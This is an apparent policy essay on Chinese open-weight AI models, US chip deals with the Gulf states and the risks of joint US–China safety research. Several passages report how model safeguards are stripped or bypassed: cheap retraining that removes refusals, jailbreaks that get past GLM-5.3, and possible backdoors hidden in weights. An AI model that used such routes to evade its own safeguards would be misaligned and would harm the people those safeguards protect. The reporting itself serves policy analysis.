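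The chairmen accept that these companies had ordinary reasons for using the models, which are cheap, perform well and are easy to adapt. American developers offer nothing comparable at the price. But the chairmen fear a repeat of Huawei, whose cheap telephone equipment spread through rural America until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. They also found tenders in which the Chinese military sought some of the same model families that American companies use.

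The chairmen's 12 recommendations include an American programme to build open-weight models, systematic testing of Chinese ones and an "AI bill of materials" listing for buyers the models inside a product, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). They would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

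### The case against barring them

The comparison with Huawei is weaker than the chairmen suggest. Telephone companies had to replace equipment on thousands of towers, whereas DoorDash estimated that it could switch from most of its Chinese models almost immediately, though replacing one that was embedded in a larger system could take six months. Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid any Chinese developer, so this use gives Beijing little direct income. The committees accept that running a model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China.

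Some dangers remain wherever the model runs. Senator Tom Cotton, in a letter reported by Semafor, argued that a Chinese developer could hide a back door in the weights and that inspection gives only limited assurance. The House report cites research that found some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects. These risks are a good reason to keep such models away from power grids and military contracts, but a much weaker reason to worry about a chatbot that changes holiday bookings.

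Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that run open models, said excellent open-source models "should be used". CNAS (2026), which quoted him, opposes both a general ban and inaction. It wants more evidence about the risks, along with direct action to weaken Chinese developers.

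An article in Just Security proposes one safety standard for every model, American or foreign, and predicts that no Chinese model would currently come close to passing. Under this standard, Chinese developers could qualify by making their models safer, which a ban based on origin wouldn't allow. The standard would also identify unsafe models from careless American developers. But a model with a well-hidden back door could pass, so governments might still want to exclude foreign models from their most sensitive systems.

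### Why nobody can recall published weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy the file, change it, rename it and build it into another product. The developer can withdraw its own copy or put stricter terms on the next version, but existing copies keep working. The House report mentions that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Even if Beijing does so, Airbnb can keep using the Qwen models it already has.

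Safeguards also become much weaker. Developers of closed models usually train them to refuse harmful requests and add separate filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. Someone who runs a model on their own computers can leave out the filters and retrain the model to stop refusing. According to the House report, retraining Z.ai's latest model, GLM-5.3, cost an estimated $4,400 and lowered refusal rates from about 95% to between 3% and 6%.

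A ban on American companies using Chinese models would not stop criminals from using them. In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. According to public reports the chairmen cite, the attacker used a hacking tool developed in China and powered by a DeepSeek model. South Korea is an American ally, but no American rule about contractors could have protected its banks.

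The chairmen's own remedy is for American developers to publish better models, which would be just as open. DoorDash could switch to them, and the Chinese army could download them too. That may be justified to compete with Chinese developers, but it is hard to reconcile with a policy of withholding American AI from China.

### What government tests found

How much this matters depends on what the models can do. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has tested several Chinese models. In May 2026 it judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as a model OpenAI had released six months earlier. In hacking, it matched an Anthropic model that was only four months older.

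| Test (score in %) | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning known software flaws into attacks | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Fixing faults in real software | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| School-competition mathematics | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The size of the gap depends heavily on the test. The mathematics questions are too easy to separate the models. GLM-5.2 scored about half as high as the American models on the program-rewriting test. CAISI wrote that test itself and has not published it, so no developer could have trained on the answers. A government that relied on public tests might think China had almost caught up.

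GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used a public jailbreak. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks without a stated harmful purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

The British and American institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July. In one test, models tried to break into a simulated company network, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models finished it in six and seven. In another test, of 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target,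 while the best American models did so in about 20. The testers had switched off the American models' filters, so the figures compare the models' abilities rather than what an ordinary customer could do with them.

These results were out of date within weeks. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay, *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reported.

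The two weeks achieved little. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Like Claude Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 could build a complete attack by itself. By then, Anthropic's selected partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Keeping Mythos Preview closed therefore gave defenders about five months, which was useful, but many organisations take much longer than that to replace old software.

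### Moonshot's cut in hacking ability

Moonshot tried a different method with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, removing material about cyberattacks from the model's training before publishing the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%.

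The method suits open weights better than training a model to refuse, because anyone who removes a refusal can use an ability the model still has, whereas a missing ability has to be taught again, which takes suitable data and skill. But Moonshot's cut was small. It removed 9.5 points, about a sixth, of the 57.5 points by which the score would otherwise have risen from one model to the next. A model that is good at programming can probably derive much of hacking from general knowledge of software. Removing more would also have made the model less useful to people who defend networks.

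Moonshot did this without any agreement between governments. It may have wanted to reassure foreign customers or to avoid an American ban, and either motive would give other Chinese companies a reason to do the same. The joint assessment in July had also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting attacks. There is no evidence that this finding influenced Moonshot, but publishing test results is an easy way for one country to put pressure on another's developers.

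Outsiders can check only part of what Moonshot reported. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, praised the company's frank account of the cut but pointed out that nobody could verify the figures until Moonshot released the weights. Now that it has, testers can measure the 81%, but they would need the earlier version of the model to measure the 90.5%, so they have to take Moonshot's word for the size of the drop.

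Restraint by one company also does little if a rival publishes a more dangerous model. An attacker who finds Kimi K3.1 Pro inadequate can download GLM-5.3. Moonshot alone bore the loss of usefulness from its restraint, and the public benefited only if no comparable model was available elsewhere. An agreed limit on what developers may publish would deal with this problem if it covered both American and Chinese open-weight developers.

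The most practical part of this voluntary caution may be the delay between offering a model online and publishing its weights. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 online on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes released their assessment on 23 July, when Moonshot could still change its plans. CNAS recommends that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. An assessment of an open-weight model is far more useful before the weights are published. Two governments could agree on a waiting period without sharing any technology. At present the developer decides how long to wait, and nothing obliges it to act on what the testers find.

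## Chip deals with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

China is both authoritarian and a rival, so American policy towards it can't show which matters more. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are a better test. V-Dem classes both as closed autocracies, like China, but they are American security partners and neither is competing for the lead in frontier models. The United States has approved advanced chips for both, so it doesn't withhold AI from states just because of how they govern.

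### G42's break with Chinese suppliers

The deals began with G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. G42 used Huawei equipment and had invested in Chinese companies, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance. American officials feared G42 would pass American technology to China. By early 2024, under pressure from Washington, G42 said it had sold its Chinese investments and was removing Chinese hardware.

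In April 2024 Microsoft paid $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and the two companies signed an agreement on security and acceptable use after consulting the US and UAE governments. By late 2025 Microsoft's export licences for the UAE covered chips with the combined computing power of about 82,000 of Nvidia's older A100s, or roughly 26,000 H100s.

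Washington later applied the same condition more widely. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026), G42 and its Saudi counterpart, Humain, had to phase out Huawei hardware and divest from Chinese platforms to get chips. The magazine, which favours a more restrained American foreign policy, compared this to a "loyalty test".

### The campus and the Saudi plans

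When Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the U.S. and UAE governments announced a 5-gigawatt campus of data centres, starting with 1 gigawatt. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) named G42 as the leader of a consortium with American partners. Reuters reported that the UAE might import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies. The main project is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster (Hancock, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*, 2026).

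Saudi Arabia launched Humain the same month. The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund owns it, and its partners include Nvidia, AMD, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026). In November 2025 Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, and Musk announced a 500-megawatt data centre with the company. Hours later the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, about 6% of Humain's planned purchase, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

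Humain's next deal was smaller. In October 2026 it announced plans for about 27,000 Nvidia chips and up to 84 megawatts of computing capacity. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that an unnamed American customer will use 50 of those megawatts.

Humain's plan works out at about 3.1 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 1 gigawatt at the Abu Dhabi campus would power roughly 320,000 chips. If each is at least as fast as Nvidia's B200, which scores 2.3 times as high as an H100 under the export rules, the total is about 730,000 H100-equivalents. That is nine times the capacity Cottier and Bye estimate for Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. Even the first 200 megawatts would provide nearly twice the Chinese site's capacity.

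### A standing exemption for the UAE

On 10 July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped requiring licences for many of the UAE's chips. Its rule, in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), exempts three kinds of recipient:

- Emirati government agencies, including the defence ministry and the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or contractors
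- G42 and its cloud company, Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

The rule sets no limit on the number of chips. Other companies in the UAE must still get a licence or ask the Commerce Secretary to add them to the list, which takes about a month. The bureau also promised to look favourably on applications to export chips for MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that Tahnoun also chairs.

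G42 and Core42 will lose their exemption on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies or get a new approval. The rule doesn't define what becoming American involves. If G42 only had to register in Delaware, it could meet the condition while Tahnoun kept control.

The terms for China are far stricter. Selling it even the older H200 requires a licence that rules out military use, while the Emirati armed forces can buy better chips without a licence.

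Saudi Arabia did not get the same exemption, so Humain still depends on licences. V-Dem classifies the two monarchies as having the same form of government, so that cannot explain the difference. The rule's explanation starts with the UAE's help against Iran, including its "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign in 2026. Trade, investment and Emirati export controls come next. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* also presented the new access as recognition of the UAE's support for American security.

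### The war reaches the data centres

The same war made the Gulf less attractive for data centres. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE on 1 March, starting fires and knocking out banking apps across the region. Iran also attacked an Amazon site in Bahrain, and later attacked it again with cruise missiles. In September Amazon told customers to move their data elsewhere and gave no date for finishing repairs, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

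*AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (Egypt Independent, 2026) explains that attacking data centres suited Iran's strategy of answering military force with economic pain. Responsible Statecraft adds that Iran also had a military motive, because American forces used Anthropic's Claude, which runs on Amazon's cloud, to assess intelligence and identify targets. This doesn't show that the Emirati sites did any of that work, but Iran's Revolutionary Guards still published a list of 29 technology targets in the region. G42 was one of only two non-American companies on it.

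The war has not stopped construction. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported that G42's data-centre company finished the first two buildings on the Abu Dhabi campus in December. Finding tenants may be harder, as OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the campus but had not signed a lease by September. At that point, Emirati officials were also considering putting data centres underground.

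| Project | Planned size | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi campus | 5 gigawatts | Buildings for the first 200 megawatts finished |
| OpenAI's share of the campus | 1 gigawatt | No lease by September |
| Humain with Nvidia | 84 megawatts | First phase due by the end of the year, most of it from mid-2027 |
| Humain with AMD | Not stated | Running and serving customers |
| Amazon in the UAE and Bahrain | Already open | Damaged, with no date for full service |

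Humain's AMD systems were running by about the end of August, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure*.

### Why Washington made the deals

AI companies need huge amounts of money and electricity, and the Gulf has both. Emirati investment in the United States is over $1 trillion, according to the July rule, and in 2025 the UAE also promised to finance American data centres at least as large as those on its own campus. A monarchy can assign land and power stations to a project much faster than an American utility can connect one. But electricity is still limited, and the full campus could use an amount equal to as much as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

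Supporters also say that if America refused to sell, the Gulf would buy from Huawei. For AI chips this threat was probably weak, because Chinese companies already want more chips than Huawei can make. The argument is stronger for networks and cloud services, where Huawei was an established supplier. G42 made a real concession when it broke with China, and it did so for the prospect of American chips.

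The best argument for the deals may be that they give Washington continuing leverage. Chips become outdated within a few years, so a buyer that breaks its promises can't easily replace them. But Washington gave up much of it in the July rule. The exemption for Emirati government agencies has no end date, and only G42 and Core42 face a deadline. American companies will also find it harder to support a cut-off once they have spent billions on data centres in Abu Dhabi. Microsoft alone has committed $15.2 billion.

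The general agreements look fairly secure. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that the deals should survive the turmoil at Nvidia because they rest on agreements between governments. Congress may add its own conditions, since the Chip Security Act would also cover chips exported to the UAE.

### Repression, leaks and seizure

Both governments have used technology against their critics. In 2019 The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials considered the messaging app ToTok an Emirati spying tool, and company records linked the app to G42. ToTok denied spying. In 2022 an American jury convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as an agent for Saudi Arabia after he looked up private information about the kingdom's critics.

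The problem is worse in the UAE because Tahnoun both oversees national security and chairs the company building the campus. The Intercept (2026) connects many of Abu Dhabi's rights violations to MGX through him.

The Gulf states didn't need Nvidia's best chips for any of this, just as China didn't need them for facial recognition. The new data centres would matter more for reading and summarising everyone's messages. The July rule contains no safeguard against that use. It even lets the Emirati government receive some goods without a licence that the United States restricts for "crime control". Those restrictions are meant to keep police equipment from governments that abuse human rights.

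China could also obtain the chips or rent access to them. Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, reports that critics fear Beijing could end up renting the UAE's computing power. Large rentals of this kind now need a licence under the remote-access rule of November 2026. Diverting chips from a large campus would be hard to hide, especially where American companies run the buildings, but a few hundred chips bought for a government ministry would be harder to track. The UAE is one of the world's busiest trading hubs, and the remote-access rule mentions smuggling networks that might exploit the country's ports and airports.

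The most serious risk is that the government could seize the data centres in a crisis. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei noted that an undemocratic government could do this and use the AI inside, but he considered it less dangerous than China, which can develop frontier models itself. The UAE would also lose its supply of new chips and probably its American protection. But a ruler who thought his own survival was at stake might accept those losses, and no parliament or court in Abu Dhabi could stop him. If American companies had stored their models' weights there, he would have those too.

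### Anthropic's memo on Gulf money

Anthropic declined Saudi money in 2024. In July 2025 WIRED published a message in which its CEO, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He acknowledged that this would enrich "dictators", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

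Amodei reasoned that the Gulf had $100 billion or more to invest, and that Anthropic would struggle to stay at the frontier without some of it. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* presented this as another company abandoning its ethics for money. Amodei was willing to give Gulf rulers a share of the profits but not control of the technology. The investment had to be "narrowly scoped, purely financial", according to the memo reported by The American Bazaar.

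That distinction is reasonable, but it is hard to maintain over several rounds of fundraising. An investor who may provide the next few billion dollars has influence even without a board seat, a danger the memo raised. MGX co-led Anthropic's February 2026 round, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reported that MGX and Qatar's sovereign fund both joined the $65 billion round that followed. Fitzgerald's *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (2026) reported that MGX was among the big winners when Anthropic went public in November.

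Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) notes that MGX also owns stakes in OpenAI and xAI. This weakens both sides of the argument about the memo. If Anthropic had refused the money, Abu Dhabi would still have owned stakes in frontier AI companies, and Anthropic would have fallen behind those that accepted. But since all three accepted, the money gave none of them an obvious advantage, and an unelected government now owns part of each. They might all have done better to refuse together, but none could count on the others to do so.

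In the memo, Amodei told his staff that he saw a conflict with his principles but had decided that falling behind would be worse. Governments that sell chips to the Gulf can make the same excuse. A critic quoted by The Intercept concluded that Anthropic's case against authoritarian governments was more cynical than sincere, but the memo suggests that Amodei's motives were more complicated.

### Alignment or form of government

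Democracy once mattered more in American chip export rules. All eighteen countries in the top tier of Biden's January 2025 rule were democracies. But some democracies, including Switzerland, Poland and Portugal, were in the middle tier with the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

The July 2026 rule moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, a list of favoured destinations that includes Britain and Japan. India and Hungary, which V-Dem classifies as electoral autocracies, were already on it. Taiwan, a democracy that makes most of Nvidia's chips, has long been in a less favoured group. The groups clearly don't separate democracies from autocracies. However, only approved recipients get the full benefits of the UAE's new status, and Taiwanese companies can generally buy AI chips without a licence.

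The State Department launched a group called Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Its members sign a non-binding declaration about working with trusted partners and reducing risky dependence on others. Japan, South Korea, Britain, Israel, Australia and Singapore were among the first to sign. Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026, and India in February. V-Dem classifies four of those nine as autocracies. Saudi Arabia was not among these early members.

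In practice, then, the United States judges a state by whether it is on the American side, above all against China and Iran, rather than by its elections or civil liberties. Private interests may also have played a part. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2026 that a company backed by Tahnoun had agreed to buy 49% of the Trump family's cryptocurrency business for $500 million, days before Trump returned to office. The White House denied any conflict of interest.

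Supporters of a democratic lead could reply that democracies have often worked with less dangerous autocracies against a greater danger. The UAE can't challenge the United States militarily or build a rival to Nvidia, while China might do both. This is a sound reason to treat the two differently, but it is about power, and it would apply equally to a China that held free elections and still wanted to push American forces out of Asia.

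The argument from democratic values therefore can't justify the policy as it stands. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security cited China's monitoring of its citizens as one reason for restricting chips, but its 2026 rule on the UAE doesn't mention surveillance. Amodei's coalition would require members to reject AI-powered repression, whereas the UAE got its chips by dropping Huawei, helping against Iran and investing in America. Beijing could hardly meet those terms, and the American rules don't offer it more chips for treating its citizens better.

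## Joint safety research with Chinese scientists

Sharing chips or model weights directly increases a rival's AI capabilities. Safety research looks like a better area for cooperation, because Americans are safer if Chinese engineers know how to keep an AI system under control. But the same knowledge may help those engineers build a more capable system.

### Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing

Stanford University's AI Index for 2022 found that the number of AI papers American and Chinese researchers wrote together had grown about fivefold since 2010. In AI safety, Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, and that it was still first in 2022, the last year for which they had complete data. But most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

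American companies also did research in China. Microsoft opened a laboratory in Beijing in 1998 under Kai-Fu Lee, who later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. Neural networks process information in layers, and beyond a certain number, adding more layers used to make a network worse. In 2015 a team at the laboratory led by Kaiming He solved this problem with a shortcut that carries the input of each block of layers past the block and adds it to the output, so that the block only has to learn a correction. This made networks with more than a hundred layers practical, and today's language models still use the shortcut.

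American AI companies have therefore benefited a good deal from work done in Beijing, and so have companies that help China watch its citizens. Jian Sun, one of the four researchers, became chief scientist of Megvii, a facial-recognition company that the United States put on its Entity List in 2019 over the repression of the Uyghurs.

That year the Financial Times reported that researchers at the laboratory had written three papers with people affiliated with the National University of Defense Technology, which the Chinese military runs. One paper described a way to reconstruct a person's surroundings from an image of their face, which critics thought could help with surveillance. Microsoft defended the work as basic research.

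Critics made two complaints. One was that the papers helped a competitor. That is hard to show when anyone can read them, although working together also passes on skills that a paper leaves out. The other was that Microsoft shouldn't work with the Chinese military at all, even if the military learned nothing new. A laboratory can stop working with the military without leaving China. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Microsoft had stopped the Beijing laboratory from working on facial recognition and from hiring people from universities with military ties.

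Brookings also preferred weighing the risks of joint research to ending it. It noted that China was a major research partner of the six other governments in its forum on AI cooperation. An American withdrawal would therefore leave many of China's foreign research ties in place.

### A safety method that made models more useful

Reinforcement learning from human feedback shows why safety research can worry governments. A developer asks people to compare pairs of answers from a model. It then trains a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and adjusts the first model until its answers score well. Developers use the method to discourage harmful answers, but it also makes models more useful, because people prefer answers that are correct and do what they asked.

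The method can make a model much more useful. In 2022 OpenAI researchers used it on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and people preferred that model's answers to those of an ordinary model with 175 billion. A company short of chips would find such a method especially valuable.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) raises a different concern about the same method: raters can reward loyalty to Communist Party ideology as easily as respect for freedom. RAND also describes two less direct ways safety work can help a rival. A test of whether a model can hack computers could be used to train a model to hack. Research into how models work internally has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which help developers who can't buy the best chips.

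China has many skilled researchers, who will probably discover most of these methods themselves. RAND accepts this but thinks that even a few months' lead could matter if AI starts to advance much faster. That is a reason to keep new methods secret, but not old ones. For example, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the basic technique of learning from human preferences in 2017, and refusing to discuss it with Chinese developers would protect nothing because they already use it routinely.

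### Why the nuclear locks were easier to share

In the early 1960s, the United States described Permissive Action Links, which are coded locks for nuclear weapons, to the Soviet Union. The locks gave the Soviet Union better control of its own weapons but no advantage over the United States, because they made a weapon no more destructive and, if anything, slightly slower to use. Sharing methods for training AI on human feedback does give the recipient an advantage, because they also improve the product.

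American officials still hesitated to share the locks with Pakistan, according to RAND, because they feared it would then feel able to keep its nuclear weapons closer to readiness. RAND compares this to giving a driver seatbelts and brakes, which may encourage faster driving. Likewise, if AI became more reliable, the Chinese military might be more willing to use it where a failure could start a war.

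Personal contact also mattered. American and Soviet experts already knew each other when the United States shared the locks, whereas a lack of earlier contact hindered sharing with China and Pakistan. RAND therefore recommends that American and Chinese specialists start meeting before they have anything sensitive to exchange. It suggests they discuss how to manage risks, report accidents and run a safety institute, but not technical methods.

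The United States could also learn from these conversations. When RAND wrote, China had three regulations on AI systems, all of which required some form of incident reporting, while American officials were still discussing the idea.

ITIF, a technology policy institute in Washington, has promoted a more ambitious plan by Daniel Castro. He uses the Cold War precedent to argue for incident reporting and for joint research and red-team testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. He doesn't think the two countries need similar laws for any of this. But testing comes much closer to secret information than discussing accident reports does.

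### Which research is safest to share

Bucknall and colleagues make the most careful attempt to separate safer topics from riskier ones. They ask whether joint work could advance AI everywhere, help a rival more than oneself, reveal sensitive information or give a partner a chance to do harm. The paper's summary lists three risks because it combines the first two, but the ratings keep all four separate.

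| Area of research | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Reveals secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Testing of models | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

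Protocols are best suited to cooperation because they mostly contain what both sides already know. For example, American and Chinese experts could agree on what counts as an AI incident, or on how a company should protect its model weights from theft, without describing any company's actual defences. The main danger is political. Chinese organisations have sometimes promoted international telecommunications standards that favoured Chinese companies and then imposed them on foreign companies in China, though Bucknall and colleagues consider this the exception.

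Verification suits joint research because it only has to confirm a claim. Checking a company's statement that it trained a model on a particular set of data reveals much less than finding out what data it used, which could expose a valuable secret. The Open Skies Treaty, under which states flew over each other's territory, worked on a similar principle. It allowed only certified sensors with an agreed resolution, so each state knew in advance how much the others would see.

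Joint research still carries some danger. An inspector who counts chips in a data centre may also learn how its owner guards it, and a partner could hide a flaw in a jointly built verification tool and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. Neither government would trust a tool that the other had built alone, which is a good reason to build them together.

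Shared infrastructure is riskier because it has so many uses: a computing centre for safety research could also train a dangerous model. Testing also carries risk, because a good tester finds ways to get the best performance out of a model. For example, researchers discovered that models solved many more problems when told to "think step by step", and developers then built that instruction into some of their products. Bucknall and colleagues see less danger in testing for false or biased answers, or in testing models in many languages, where foreign partners are especially useful.

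The ratings are the researchers' own judgements and cover only the risks of cooperation, so a topic can score well because the two sides exchange very little. Agreeing on a definition of an incident is almost risk-free, for example, but it can't prevent accidents until people use the definition to report incidents. Verification is the more promising of the two safer areas because the two governments can't agree to limit AI without it.

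Open weights have also changed the case for joint testing since the paper appeared. The American and British institutes that tested Kimi K3 in July 2026 learned a good deal about its hacking ability without access to any Chinese laboratory's secrets. Chinese testers can't examine closed American models in the same way. Joint testing would therefore give China more new access than it would give the United States, and Washington might prefer to exchange results instead.

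### How a safer method can increase the danger

Even a method that gives a rival no new ability can backfire if it encourages the rival to take more risks. Suppose the chance of a disaster depends on how fast a country develops AI:

risk = hazard per unit of speed × speed

If a shared safety method halves the hazard and the country keeps to its old speed, the risk also halves. If the country responds by going 1.5 times as fast, the risk is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of what it was, so sharing the method still helped. At twice the old speed, the two effects cancel out. At 2.5 times, the risk is 1.25 times what it was, and everyone would have been safer without the method.

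*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a related temptation, in which states decide whether to deploy a technology before they have learned how to make it safe. Suppose a government can deploy a modest military system with a 2% chance of disaster or a powerful one with a 20% chance. It wants the powerful system but won't accept a risk above 15%, so it chooses the modest one. A rival then shares a method that cuts the powerful system's risk to 12%. The government switches, and the chance of disaster rises from 2% to 12%.

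If the method had cut the risk of the powerful system to 1%, the switch would have made everyone safer. The result also depends on what the government was doing before. A government desperate enough to deploy the powerful system at a 20% risk would now run a 12% risk. Stafford and colleagues find that safety improvements can fail or backfire when rivals are not yet deploying their riskiest technology. The case for sharing is therefore stronger when rivals are already reckless, which is probably also when their governments are least willing to share.

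Chinese developers already release open-weight models with weak safeguards. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 even though simple techniques got past its safeguards most of the time. Better safeguards would therefore probably do more good than harm. But scientists should be much more cautious about sharing methods that make AI only somewhat more reliable for nuclear command, because these might tempt Washington or Beijing to reconsider their 2024 agreement to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control.

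Chinese companies are also short of chips, so they would struggle to go 2.5 times as fast, however safe they felt. American companies have more room to speed up, so they may need closer watching. If one company changed its pace, its rivals could follow. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, players based their choices partly on their opponent's last move.

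A government could share knowledge in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the leading state shares some discoveries and the lagging state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. Such a pact can sometimes hold without an outside enforcer, presumably because a state that breaks it would lose access to future discoveries. When the prize for winning is large, the pact is harder to sustain, and whether it holds depends on the size of the gap between the two states. The leader would also need a way to check that the other state was keeping its promise.

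### What earlier restrictions did

Congress has already restricted cooperation with China in space. Since 2011, the Wolf Amendment has barred NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China unless Congress authorises it or NASA certifies in advance that the work won't transfer sensitive technology.

The ban did not stop China from finishing its own space station in 2022 or bringing back rock from the far side of the Moon in 2024. China was investing heavily in space anyway, so its success doesn't show whether the ban slowed it down or pushed it to work harder. The harm to American science is easier to see. China brought back Moon rock in 2020, but NASA-funded scientists could not apply to study it until NASA cleared them in 2023. In 2013, NASA officials turned Chinese scientists away from a conference on distant planets, and Wolf said they had misread his law.

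The exception has been useful, however. In early 2021 the American and Chinese space agencies exchanged data on the orbits of their spacecraft around Mars to avoid a collision. This exchange closely resembles a warning about an AI accident, because it gave neither side a better spacecraft and a crash would have hurt both.

The US Justice Department ran the China Initiative from 2018 to 2022 to catch economic spies, but it also prosecuted academics accused of hiding their ties to China. Several of those cases failed, including one against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

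Investigations can discourage legitimate research as well as spying. The National Institutes of Health, the largest public funder of American medical research, began its own inquiries into foreign ties in 2018. Jia, Roberts, Wang and Yang (2024) studied more than 113,000 scientists and found that, afterwards, those who had worked with Chinese colleagues became less productive than those who had worked with colleagues in other countries. The study covers part of the pandemic, which may have disrupted Chinese partnerships more than others. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,300 Chinese-American scientists, and 72% said they didn't feel safe as academic researchers.

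AI may be especially vulnerable to this effect. MacroPolo, a research group in Chicago, found that 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned one in the United States. If these researchers leave because they feel under suspicion, some will take their knowledge to China. That would transfer much more knowledge than most joint papers do.

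### Senator Hawley's bill

In January 2025, days after DeepSeek's reasoning model shook American stock markets, the Republican senator Josh Hawley introduced a far broader ban. His office gave the aim as "cutting China off from American ingenuity" in *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*.

The U.S. Senate bill *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* would ban trade with China in AI technology and intellectual property. It would also forbid Americans to do AI research in China, to work with any Chinese university, laboratory or company, or to send them information about AI research. Americans would have to give up investments in Chinese AI companies that help the military, support surveillance or are involved in human rights abuses.

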